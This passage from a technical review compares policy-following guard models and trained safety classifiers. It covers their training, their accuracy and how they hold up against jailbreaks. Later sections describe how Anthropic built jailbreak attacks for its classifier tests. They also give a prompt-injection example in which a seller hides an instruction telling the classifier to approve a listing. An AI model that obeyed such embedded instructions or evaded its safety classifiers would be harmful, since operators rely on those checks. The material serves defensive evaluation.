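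This saves much human labelling, but if the policy is misread the same way after rewording, there is no disagreement to review. The developers also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. A real policy may need such rules, and CoPE has had little training on them.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images. Its main training set consists of 1,908 matched groups. Each group pairs one image and risk category with two policies, one that should block the image and one that should let it pass. This gives 3,816 training examples, split equally between blocking and passing.

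### How the training recipes differ

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, by reinforcement fine-tuning. The model received a policy and a text, reasoned about them and gave a label. Training rewarded it when the label matched the judgment of human experts, so the model had to find reasoning that led to that label. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of this approach but has not described the policies or examples it used. It is therefore unclear how often the same text appeared in training with opposite labels under different policies.

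DynaGuard's training data gets its variety from the number of policies. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined and paraphrased them into 40,000 policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between an invented user and an invented company's chatbot. In some conversations, the user tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.

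Labelling a long conversation against many rules is difficult even for a large model, so Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o check one rule at a time. A conversation violates the policy if it breaks any rule. DynaGuard has to learn to tell in one pass whether a conversation breaks any rule on the list. Three people checked 743 of the harder examples, and their agreement with the automatic labels, corrected for chance, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

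Hoover and colleagues first trained DynaGuard on 40,000 of these examples mixed with 40,000 from existing safety datasets. On two thirds of the mixture, the model learned to give the label y directly from the rules r and the dialogue x, with the loss −log P(y | r, x). On the rest, it learned to write a reasoning trace t before the label, with the loss −log P(t, y | r, x). Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which sampled several answers to the same input and made the better ones more likely. Because the model was trained on both formats, an operator can choose one by starting the model's output with the corresponding tag.

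*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes PolicyGuard-4B, a guard model for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Its developers generated 2,195 policies from 733 records of agents' actions. They then matched the records with policies from the same and neighbouring areas, which yielded more than 314,000 pairs. The same actions can break one policy and comply with another. Many of the pairs are probably easy to classify, though, since a policy from another area may have nothing to do with the record.

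*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, which was trained on 384,233 examples for the gaming platform Roblox. About 210,000 came from three public datasets. To create the rest, the researchers gave Roblox's policy document to a language model, which wrote attacks for each category. Three other models answered the attacks, and larger models labelled the results.

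Datasets from different sources differ in what they count as harmful. Nandwana and colleagues kept each dataset's categories and definitions instead of translating all the labels into one common scheme, and treated each category as a separate task. This exposes the model to several definitions of similar harms. They also varied whether the reasoning, the label or the category came first in the answer, so that the model would not depend on one format.

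The synthetic data came from Roblox's own policy. When Nandwana and colleagues trained a version of the model without this data, its F1 score on a test based on Roblox's categories fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. The full model had therefore learned much of that policy during training, so not all of its skill comes from adapting to the prompt. Like Llama Guard, it reads categories from its prompt but also has one operator's policy in its weights.

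*SingGuard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, comes closest to CoPE's method but adds edits that leave the label unchanged. A language model broadens or narrows a rule, adds an exemption or changes what evidence the rule requires, and the developers then recompute the label of the same text. All four combinations of old and new labels occur in the training data. For the marketplace, they could look like this:

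| Listing | Original label | Edit to the policy | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop charge | Unsafe | E1 also bans instructions for making explosives | Unsafe |
| Workshop charge | Unsafe | E1 bans only instructions for making explosives | Safe |
| Sealed fountains, no age limit stated | Safe | F1 requires the seller to state a minimum age | Unsafe |
| Sealed fountains, no age limit stated | Safe | F1 also allows sparklers | Safe |

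If every edit flipped the label, a model could learn to give an unusual answer whenever the policy is unusual. The first and last rows prevent this. SingGuard also varies how the policy is presented. The prompt may contain all the rules, some of them, a single rule that may be irrelevant, or a condensed paraphrase. The titles and numbering also change.

Shieldstral doesn't take a policy document at all. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model with three billion parameters that receives a short instruction on how strict to be, a yes/no question and a text. For the workshop charge, the question might be "Does this listing offer a homemade explosive?" The model processes the input in a single forward pass, which means that it runs once and generates no reasoning. The software compares the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no":

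s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is 0.4, the score is 0.69.

The developers used about 54.1 million training samples, most of them from public datasets that they rewrote as questions. For another 4.4 million, a language model turned a harmless text into one that fits a chosen category of harm but avoids a closely related one. The same text then appears with a question about each category. A description of a kidnapping gets "yes" for kidnapping and "no" for physical violence, so the model cannot answer "yes" just because a text is harmful.

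This signal is narrower than SingGuard's. The label changes because the question is about a different harm, and the training includes few exemptions or rules that override each other. The marketplace would have to fit its exceptions into one question or ask several and combine the scores itself.

Nearly all these recipes use language models to label the training data, so a guard model can learn the labeling model's misreadings of a policy. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which builds guard models for agents, adds an independent check. After Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the 3,311 training records, a program tested the policy clauses against the evidence in each record and returned "unknown" when the evidence was insufficient. The developers kept both judgments but have not resolved all the disagreements. This kind of check works better for a clause like "never send payments to these accounts" than for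 one that depends on the meaning of "homemade".

### Testing whether a model reads the rules

A guard model can be trained on thousands of policies and still make little use of the one in its prompt. *LPG* tests this by taking unsafe texts whose violated rules are known and deleting only those rules from the policy, which changes the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe". DynaGuard's eight-billion-parameter version changed its answer to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with half as many parameters, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first.

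The order of the rules also affected accuracy, although it should not. When the developers shuffled the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from about 82% to 74%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%.

The experiment did not compare DynaGuard with the model it was trained from, so these results cannot establish that specialised training had eroded the ability to reason about a policy, as *LPG* infers. The deletion test also favours a model that tends to answer "safe", and Qwen3-4B without reasoning missed most violations even with the full policy. Still, 36% is low for a model built to follow custom rules. When the developers removed the entire policy, DynaGuard labelled almost everything safe, so it seems to depend more on having a policy in the prompt than on what each rule covers.

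How Hoover and colleagues built their data may explain part of this. They wrote each conversation for a particular policy and do not describe relabelling it under a policy without the violated rule. A model can therefore pick up signs of a violation, such as a chatbot giving in to a pushy user, from the conversation alone.

LPG's training addresses both weaknesses. No two training examples have the same list of policies, and an "unsafe" verdict must include the numbers of the violated rules. Unusually, LPG reasons in about ten latent tokens, which are internal states that it passes to itself without turning them into words. A larger "teacher" model writes out its reasoning about the user's intent and the relevant rules, and LPG learns to compress that reasoning into the latent tokens.

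### Scores, labels and written reasoning

The guard models differ in what they give the operator to work with.

| Guard model | Output | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | A score between 0 and 1 | Only the score |
| CoPE | One token, 0 or 1 | Only the label |
| LPG | A label and rule numbers | The rule numbers |
| DynaGuard | A label, with optional reasoning before it or an explanation after it | The reasoning or explanation, if requested |
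| SingGuard | A label, with optional rule-by-rule reasoning | A judgment on each rule in slow mode |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Reasoning, then an answer in the operator's format | The reasoning and, if requested, a rationale |

A score makes it easy to set a threshold. Shieldstral's developers use 0.5, but the marketplace could block only listings that score above 0.7, which would let through the one that scored 0.69. The marketplace should check the threshold again whenever it rewrites the question, because the new wording can also shift the scores of harmless listings.

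gpt-oss-safeguard offers no equivalent by default. One output format in OpenAI's guide has a field for confidence, which the model might fill with "high". That is a word the model generates, and an operator would have to test how often "high" is right before relying on it. Even if the software exposes the probability of the final label, the preceding reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, so the probability may say little about how close the case was.

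In its hybrid mode, SingGuard instead uses a score to decide whether to reason before giving a final answer. The model first produces only "safe" or "unsafe". The software calculates the model's confidence by dividing the probability of that word by the combined probability of both words, then compares it with a threshold, τ. If the workshop charge gets "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.97 and τ is 0.9, the model stops there. If the firework kit gets "safe" with a confidence of 0.6, the model reasons through the rules and then gives a reviewed answer. Raising τ makes the model reason about more cases. SingGuard also has a fast mode that always answers directly and a slow mode that always reasons.

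Other developers also let operators choose whether a guard model writes out its reasoning or an explanation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a guard model from the chip company NVIDIA. Its template accepts a free-form policy or a custom list of categories and includes a switch for reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's scores under some custom policies and lowered them under others. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes YuFeng-XGuard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which takes its decision from the first token and writes an explanation only when asked.

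Guard models with short outputs are better suited to checking an answer as it streams. An operator could run Shieldstral on each new section of an answer, although its developers trained it to judge whole texts, and an unfinished answer may not fit the question. Anthropic trained its output classifier to score every prefix of an answer. A reasoning model has to finish reasoning before it can block anything. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel with the answer, so that the user doesn't wait and the system can still step in if the verdict is "unsafe", though some harmful text may be visible by then.

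### Written reasoning as an audit record

When a seller complains about a blocked listing, the marketplace's staff can learn more from the model's written reasoning than from a score of 0.69. The reasoning might show, for instance, that the model interpreted "hand-finished packaging" as a homemade explosive.

SingGuard's slow mode has the strictest format. The model summarises the content, marks every rule as "hit", "not hit" or "not applicable" and cites evidence for each judgment. It has to name the rule that was hit for an "unsafe" verdict and cover the whole list for a "safe" one. A reviewer can then see whether the model skipped E1 or misapplied it. In hybrid mode, the model leaves no such record for the cases it decides quickly.

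However, OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy. For example, it might refer to an exemption for licensed sellers that is not in the marketplace's policy. OpenAI did not train the reasoning directly to look correct or acceptable, partly because such training could make it a less faithful guide to how the model works. That choice leaves errors visible in the reasoning, where a reviewer can catch them by comparing it with the policy.

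The reasoning may also have had no influence on the label. Language models generate text in order, so an explanation that follows the label cannot have helped to produce it. This applies to DynaGuard's optional explanations. It also applies to the short rationale in gpt-oss-safeguard's output if the operator follows OpenAI's advice to have the model decide first and justify afterwards. The longer text in gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning channel comes before the label, so it is the better record to keep.

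SingGuard's developers ran into a version of this problem, because even in slow mode their model begins with a provisional "safe" or "unsafe". After the first stage of training, the reasoning could end up merely defending that word. They added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several complete answers to the same case. Each answer earns a reward of

R = 0.8 · R_binary + 0.2 · R_category,

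where the first part depends on whether the final verdict is right and the second on whether the model named the right rule. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely, except for the first token, which it leaves out of the update. Suppose an answer about the workshop charge begins with "safe", finds in its reasoning that E1 applies and ends with "unsafe, E1". The model gets credit for the correction without also learning to begin with "safe". This encourages the reasoning to overrule the first guess, but it doesn't guarantee that the written steps caused the final verdict.

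The marketplace can test whether the verdict depended on E1, the rule cited in the rationale, if it stores the exact policy, listing and output of each call. It can delete E1 from the policy and run the listing again. If the model still returns "unsafe" when no remaining rule covers the listing, the verdict did not depend on E1.

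## How accurately each design applies known and new policies

Before choosing a design, the marketplace needs to know how often each one labels ordinary listings correctly when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. The published figures come in two forms that can't be converted into each other. Developers of policy-in-prompt guard models mostly report accuracy or F1 scores on test sets that contain many violations, while Anthropic mostly reports how often its fixed classifiers refuse requests in everyday traffic.

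### Several policies in one prompt

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its internal multi-policy test, which counts a text as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under every policy, and on two public datasets. One was OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, on which Inan and colleagues had also tested Llama Guard. The other was ToxicChat, which consists of users' messages to an open-source chatbot. OpenAI supplied its internal safety policies for the moderation data and a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat. It ran the same tests on Safety Reasoner and on gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a classifier.

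| Model | Correct under all policies | F1 score, 2022 moderation data | F1 score, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% looks poor, but the metric is strict. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. Suppose there were five, and that a mistake under one made a mistake under another neither more nor less likely. If a is the accuracy on each policy, then

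a⁵ = 0.463, so a ≈ 0.86.

With ten policies, the same score would mean about 93% accuracy on each. The estimate also depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent. For the five policies, accuracy would be 46.3% on each if all the mistakes fell on the same texts, and would average 89% if no text had more than one mistake.

The same calculation puts the original gpt-oss-120b at about 80% per policy, so the extra training raised per-policy accuracy by perhaps six points, compared with 13.8 points on the strict score. On the public sets, it added about 2.5 points to the larger model's F1 score and about 4 to the smaller one's. These sets deal largely with familiar harms such as hate and sexual content, which a general model already recognises fairly well.

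gpt-oss-safeguard's advantage over gpt-5-thinking also depends on the test. Both versions scored higher on the internal test and the 2022 data, and both scored slightly lower on ToxicChat. OpenAI does not say whether the policies in the internal test also appeared in training, so the result may describe policies the model already knew.

### What a dedicated classifier might add

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that an operator facing a complex risk may prefer to train one. It reports this as an observation, without giving figures or naming the classifiers or policies. The claim still carries some weight because OpenAI uses both kinds of classifier internally and had no commercial reason to play down its own release.

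One plausible reason for such a gap is that labelled examples can settle cases that the wording of a policy leaves open. A few thousand craft kits labelled by the marketplace's staff would show how they distinguish a toy from an explosive, even if nobody had managed to put the distinction into words.

The Roblox Guard experiments come closest to measuring how accurately each design applies a policy. Nandwana and colleagues built a test set of 2,872 exchanges in which Roblox's policy experts had labelled the model's answers. Roblox staff had provoked many of these answers with adversarial prompts, so the set doesn't consist only of ordinary exchanges. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given Roblox's categories in its prompt, reached an F1 score of 66.3%. Roblox Guard, trained on about 174,000 synthetic examples based on Roblox's policy, reached 79.6%.

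The model trained on one operator's policy therefore leads by 13 points, but GPT-4o is an older model without special training in applying policies, and gpt-oss-safeguard was not included in the comparison. GPT-4o's own result also varied widely. Its F1 score was 85.6% on another set, where Nandwana and colleagues compared it with expert labels to check their automatic labelling. The choice of texts and instructions can evidently change a score by more than 13 points.

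### Familiar harms

On established safety benchmarks, models that read a policy from the prompt do about as well as models with fixed categories. Across six such benchmarks, Hoover and colleagues measured an average F1 score of 81.1% for the eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard. GuardReasoner, which reasons about fixed categories, averaged 81.5%, and WildGuard, which gives only a label, averaged 80.0%. *Shieldstral* reports that the three-billion-parameter model of the same name tied with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at 84.9% across a different collection of text benchmarks.

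These ties do not contradict OpenAI's concession, because they do not involve a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labels for one policy. GuardReasoner and WildGuard are general safety models with a broad taxonomy, and the benchmarks come from several sources that define harm differently.

The definitions affect the scores a lot. Of the seven models that Nandwana and colleagues compared, Roblox Guard had the highest F1 score on ToxicChat (79.1%) but the lowest on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (70.3%). ShieldGemma, an earlier guard model from Google, scored 82.1% on the OpenAI data, almost as high as the score OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-safeguard. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts. Like Llama Guard's results, though, it suggests that the OpenAI data is a weak test of policy-following.

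### Rules that were absent from training

A better test uses rules the model has not seen, preferably ones unrelated to the usual harms. Hoover and colleagues built one for DynaGuard with 543 conversations. They combined twelve kinds of business impact with sixteen ways a guard model might fail, then sketched each conversation by hand and had language models help write it out. No rule in the test set appears in the training set. The median test policy has ten rules, compared with four in training, and the longest has 91.

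| Model | F1 score on the unseen rules |
|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 73.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B, label only | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard-8B started from | 60.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2% |
| GuardReasoner-8B, with reasoning | 22.0% |
| WildGuard | 20.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1% |

DynaGuard scored much higher than the older guard models, but the test did not suit those models. To make Llama Guard 3 check a rule such as a three-sentence limit on answers, Hoover and colleagues had to add an unsafe category called "Policy Violations" and list the rules under it. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini are more useful comparisons because they can follow instructions of any kind. DynaGuard scored 12 points higher than Qwen3-8B and only 3 points higher than GPT-4o-mini.

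In a second experiment, Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with the same recipe on different data. Before training, it scored 26.7% on the unseen rules. Training on existing safety datasets raised this to 33.3%, and training on DynaGuard's varied policies raised it to 75.4%. On WildGuard's test of ordinary harms, the model scored 79.6% after training on the safety data and 68.0% after training on the varied policies. The ability to follow unseen rules therefore came mostly from the varied policies, and learning to recognise harm added little. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data, with twice as many examples in the first stage, produced 71.8% on the unseen rules and 74.5% on WildGuard, each slightly below the best score from a single kind of data.

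The test rules are new, but the same team produced the training and test conversations with similar methods, using language models for the dialogue in both. Some of the gain may come from training on conversations where rule violations look like those in the test. Hoover and colleagues avoided much of this problem in another experiment, which used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length or format. A small language model, Ministral-8B, wrote an answer, and a guard model checked it against the instructions. If the guard model found a violation, Ministral-8B tried again with the guard model's explanation.

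Ministral-8B followed the instructions 57.3% of the time on its own and 63.8% of the time with DynaGuard's feedback. With feedback from another guard model (GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 or NemoGuard), it stayed between 56.7% and 57.3%. An answer that is too long isn't a familiar kind of harm, so DynaGuard must have based at least some of its judgments on the instructions themselves.

Roblox Guard's result on Roblox's own categories is weaker evidence about new policies, because the synthetic training data came from the same company's policy document. The test set also contains few violations of the rules most specific to Roblox. Of its 2,872 exchanges, 1,980 violate no rule. Seven of its 23 categories, including paid random items and requests for donations, have at most five examples each, so a model could miss every paid random item violation with almost no effect on its score.

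### Telling one harm from another

Shieldstral's developers ran a narrower test of whether a model can tell the harm named in the question from a closely related one. They wrote a new taxonomy of 52 detailed categories, with different names and groupings from the one behind their synthetic training data. Different language models generated the test texts. For each category, some texts match the question and others contain only a related harm.

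gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 score of 94.1% at high reasoning effort, with a policy written for each category, compared with 91.3% for Shieldstral. This is a strong result for gpt-oss-safeguard, since the test came from a competitor and followed the same contrastive idea as Shieldstral's training. Shieldstral's developers attribute gpt-oss-safeguard's lead to the detailed policies, its reasoning and its larger size.

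These scores need a baseline. On the validation set, which the developers built in a similar way, an untrained model that always answered "no" was right 37.8% of the time. About 62% of the correct answers must therefore be "yes", and a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of about 77%. The developers' results on that set look different beside this figure:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
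|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 62% | 100% | 77% |
| Public safety data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public and synthetic data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of matching texts that get a "yes". The model trained on public data has a lower F1 score than the trivial rule, although it is much more precise. The synthetic data made the model answer "yes" more often but lowered its precision. The final model combines the weights of both versions with those of a general instruction-following model, and it recovers the precision while losing only part of the recall.

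The final model uses the question, because it answers "no" to most texts that contain only a related harm. But all the test categories are harms of some kind, and ten of the twelve broad groups have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy. The test contains no rule that allows something dangerous or bans something innocent. The 91.3% score therefore doesn't show whether Shieldstral would follow a policy that let a licensed dealer advertise explosives, which its training data had always associated with "yes".

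### When the policy contradicts the usual label

The test in *SingGuard* includes examples where the policy conflicts with common ideas of harm. Its 2,000 examples fall into four equal groups, based on whether the content is harmful or harmless under the developers' standard taxonomy and whether the policy in the prompt contains a new rule that bans it or only irrelevant rules. The standard rule against the harmful content never appears in the prompt.

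On the marketplace, for example, a model should pass the workshop charge, even though it is harmful, if the policy covers only counterfeit handbags. It should flag a harmless listing for a used bicycle if the policy bans used bicycles. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

| Content under the standard taxonomy | Policy in the prompt | Right answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B-Thinking | SingGuard, slow mode |
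|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | New rule bans it | Unsafe | 52.4% | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| Harmless | Only irrelevant rules | Safe | 94.4% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| Harmful | Only irrelevant rules | Safe | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Harmless | New rule bans it | Unsafe | 38.0% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Average | | | 64.7% | 70.9% | 74.2% |

SingGuard's average of 74.2% shows that it uses the policy. A classifier that knew the standard taxonomy perfectly but ignored the policy would average 50%, because it would get everything right in the first two rows and everything wrong in the next two. SingGuard also scores 9.5 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for text and images, but only about 3 points higher than the larger Qwen3-32B-Thinking.

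Training probably did more than make the model quicker to answer "unsafe", because SingGuard catches many more violations than Qwen3-VL-8B with few additional errors. Averaged over the two rows with a new rule, it catches 66% of violations, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B. In the two rows without a new rule, where the right answer is "safe", SingGuard does slightly worse than both general models. Its average error rate there is 18%, compared with 16% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

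Yet SingGuard's verdicts are still influenced by whether a text is harmful by the usual standards. When a new rule bans the content, SingGuard enforces it for 75.8% of the harmful texts but only 57.0% of the harmless ones. When no rule applies, it errs on 27.8% of the harmful texts and 8.4% of the harmless ones. A model that judged only by the policy should show no such gaps, provided the groups were equally difficult. Both gaps are about 19 points, compared with 14 and 21 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Training made SingGuard much better at enforcing new rules, but there is little sign that it reduced the influence of the usual labels.

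The groups may differ in difficulty, since they contain different texts and rules. Language models wrote the new rules in both the training and the test data, so SingGuard probably does better on these test rules than it would on rules written by an operator. The 57.0% is the most worrying figure for the marketplace, because it means that SingGuard misses more than two in five violations of rules against things that are harmless elsewhere.

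DynaGuard's test set also includes policies that conflict with the usual labels. Some allow content that a standard taxonomy might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, while others ban language that such a taxonomy would permit. The overall F1 score of 73.1% also covers tests of counting, long policies and conversations that require several steps of reasoning, so it does not show how well DynaGuard handles the conflicts alone. DynaGuard did worse on the deletion test in *LPG*, where it changed its answer in only 36% of cases, than its score on unseen rules would suggest.

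Rewording a policy without changing its meaning is a separate test. Shieldstral's developers used one fixed question for each category, which kept wording constant in the comparison but did not measure its effect. SingGuard was trained on paraphrased rules, but the four groups in its test differ in which rules apply. The shuffling test in *LPG* came closer but changed only the order of the rules.

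The marketplace could run both tests on its own listings. It could rewrite E1 as "Listings for explosives made by the seller are banned" and count how many labels change. Since the two wordings mean the same thing, each label that changes must be wrong under one of them. It could then reverse E1 so that it allows homemade explosives, and count how many of the labels that should change stay the same. The second count would show how much the guard model relies on what it learned about danger in training instead of the policy it is given.

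### Where a fixed classifier makes its mistakes

A fixed classifier has only one policy to apply, so these tests do not apply to it. Its accuracy depends on how well it learned that policy, especially near the boundary. The improved chemical-weapons classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, but the errors were concentrated in chemistry, where the false-positive rate ranged from 1.5% on MMLU questions to 26% on graduate-level GPQA questions. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge a more noticeable increase in false positives on everyday chemistry questions from WildChat.

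An average over all traffic can hide this almost completely. Suppose one harmless conversation in a thousand involves graduate-level chemistry, and the classifier blocks 26% of those. This adds 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, even though the classifier would block about a quarter of a research chemist's conversations on the subject. The marketplace would face the same problem with sellers of legal fireworks, who may be a tiny share of its customers but would bear most of the mistakes.

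Anthropic's later systems refuse much less overall. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the researchers set the thresholds of an input and output classifier pair, and of an exchange classifier, so that each design refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. For the two-stage system that followed, they applied the same limit to the second-stage classifier alone. The final system, which adds probes, flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers score real conversations without blocking them.

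The large drop from 0.38% to 0.05% does not come from a controlled comparison. The 0.38% figure is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample with a policy that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic flagged by a system covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the flagged conversations may have been harmful, and the share of harmless traffic flagged would then be even lower. Neither figure measures how often the newer system would wrongly flag a chemist's requests.

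F1 scores for guard models can't be compared directly with these rates. A guard model that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts would have an F1 score of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of each, higher than any in this comparison. On a marketplace with 100,000 harmless drafts a day, it would block 5,000 of them, while a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would block 50. Part of that difference comes from the texts, because safety benchmarks contain many more near misses than everyday traffic does. Anthropic's classifiers also do much worse on a set of near misses, as their GPQA result shows. A fair comparison would run both designs on the same harmless traffic and borderline cases, with thresholds or policy wording adjusted until both caught the same share of violations.

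## Robustness to attack: trained and prompted classifiers compared

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar comparison, using jailbreak attempts instead of borderline cases. They put a trained system and three prompted systems in front of the same model, then measured how many attacks got through and how many everyday conversations each system refused. The trained system did best on every measure. This is strong evidence for training a classifier but weaker evidence for fixing the policy in its weights.

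### Anthropic's head-to-head test

Sharma and colleagues compared trained and prompted classifiers as protection for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The trained system used chemical-weapons input and output classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The three prompted systems used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for both classifiers. One received only a description of the task (zero-shot prompting), another reasoned in writing before giving a verdict (chain of thought), and the third had 32 labelled examples from the trained classifiers' data in its prompt. The researchers also tested the protected model with no classifier, so its only defence was its own safety training.

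Each attack tried to get an answer to one of ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers built the attacks by combining jailbreak methods from the literature, methods from their own red teaming and text transformations such as translation. They discarded any prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This removed attacks that had distorted the question too much to be useful, which probably explains why a far larger share of attacks succeeded against the unguarded model here than in the sample from the red-teaming programme, where about 14% did.

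The final test used 5,681 attack attempts whose methods had not been used to augment the training data. Some were entirely new, and some aimed specifically at getting past classifiers. An attack counted as successful if the model addressed the original question without refusing, and its answer covered at least two distinct harmful topics and at least a quarter of the topics in helpful-only answers.

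| System | Classifier model | Attack success rate | Added refusals, 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | None | 86% | None |
| Prompted, all three versions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Higher than the trained system's | Higher than the trained system's |
| Trained | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Under 5% | 0.38 percentage points |

Sharma and colleagues show the prompted classifiers' results only in a chart, so the table gives their rank. The trained system also added the least computation.

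The 5,681 attempts were not independent, because they shared ten questions and a limited stock of methods. The methods were also new only to the input classifier. The output classifier checks answers, and an unfamiliar attack can produce a familiar kind of answer. In a related experiment, output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the others. The researchers think this is partly because the held-out attacks more often degraded the protected model's answers, making those answers look suspicious.

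The rise of 0.38 percentage points corresponds to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. Given sampling error, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points, so small differences between systems on this measure could be due to chance. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the protected model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the rise on general traffic.

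Different thresholds would probably not have changed the ranking, because the prompted classifiers did worse on both attacks and refusals, and a new threshold could have improved one only by making the other worse.

### Adding more examples to the prompt

An operator who doesn't want to train a classifier can put more examples in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They collected training examples that the zero-shot classifier had misclassified, kept those shorter than 1,000 tokens, and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. At a fixed false-positive limit, the prompted classifier generally caught more attacks with more examples, but it still did not match the smaller trained classifier.

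For the marketplace, this method would mean pasting misjudged firework listings into the prompt. Each listing makes the prompt longer on every call. Fine-tuning can use far more examples without lengthening the prompt.

The experiment does not show how well prompting can work at best. The 1,000-token limit kept long attacks out of the prompt, while the trained classifiers' data included much longer texts. A model that can handle longer prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet might narrow the gap further.

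### What the experiment isolates

The input-side test is good at isolating the effect of training, because the trained classifier and the zero-shot baseline received the same instructions but had different weights. The instructions described the task and included warnings to watch for disguises and not to be overzealous with innocent conversations. The prompted model was the larger of the two, so size cannot explain the trained classifier's lead.

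Safety training might explain part of the difference. The trained classifier started from a base model, while the prompted Sonnet presumably kept the concept of harm it learned in safety training. The results for output classifiers are harder to interpret because the trained one scores every token and the prompted one answers in words.

However, the shared instructions leave out the constitution's lists, including a harmless list with more than a hundred entries. The trained classifiers had learned from examples that the chemistry of fireworks is acceptable, while the zero-shot classifier had to infer this from general advice about innocent conversations. The marketplace would be making a similar comparison if it trained one classifier on thousands of listings written for E1 and F1, and gave the other only the instruction to flag dangerous explosives.

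The test therefore covers two of the six combinations that an operator might want to compare.

| Classifier | Short description in the prompt | Full policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| General model with no training for the task | Tested | Not tested |
| Model trained on this one policy | Tested | Not tested |
| Model trained to apply any policy | Not tested | Not tested |

gpt-oss-safeguard belongs in the bottom right cell. OpenAI released it after this experiment, and a general model is a poor substitute for it, as the gap between the two on OpenAI's multi-policy test suggests. That test did not involve attacks, so it can't show how a guard model with the full constitution in its prompt would have done against the 5,681 attempts.

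Anthropic also designed every part of the test, from the policy to the grading. Some of the attack methods came from red teaming of earlier prototypes. Sharma and colleagues had put prompted classifiers through external red teaming before they chose fine-tuning, so the set may include attacks already known to beat a prompted classifier. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas participants in Anthropic's red-teaming programme could adjust theirs after each failure.

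### When the content contains instructions

Policy-in-prompt guard models have a particular weakness because they receive the policy and the text under review as one sequence of tokens. Markers show which part comes from the operator, but the model has to learn in training to follow instructions only from that part. A seller could add a sentence to the workshop-charge listing that instructs the classifier to approve it. Researchers call such instructions **prompt injection**.

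OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on examples with contradictory messages, and the model learned to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user message. OpenAI then tested whether a user message could get the model to break a rule in a system or developer message. In the prompt-injection test, the user tries to get the model to output a certain phrase, which the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. A score of 1 means the model always resisted.

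| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Forbidden phrase, rule in system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Forbidden phrase, rule in developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Secret password, rule in system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
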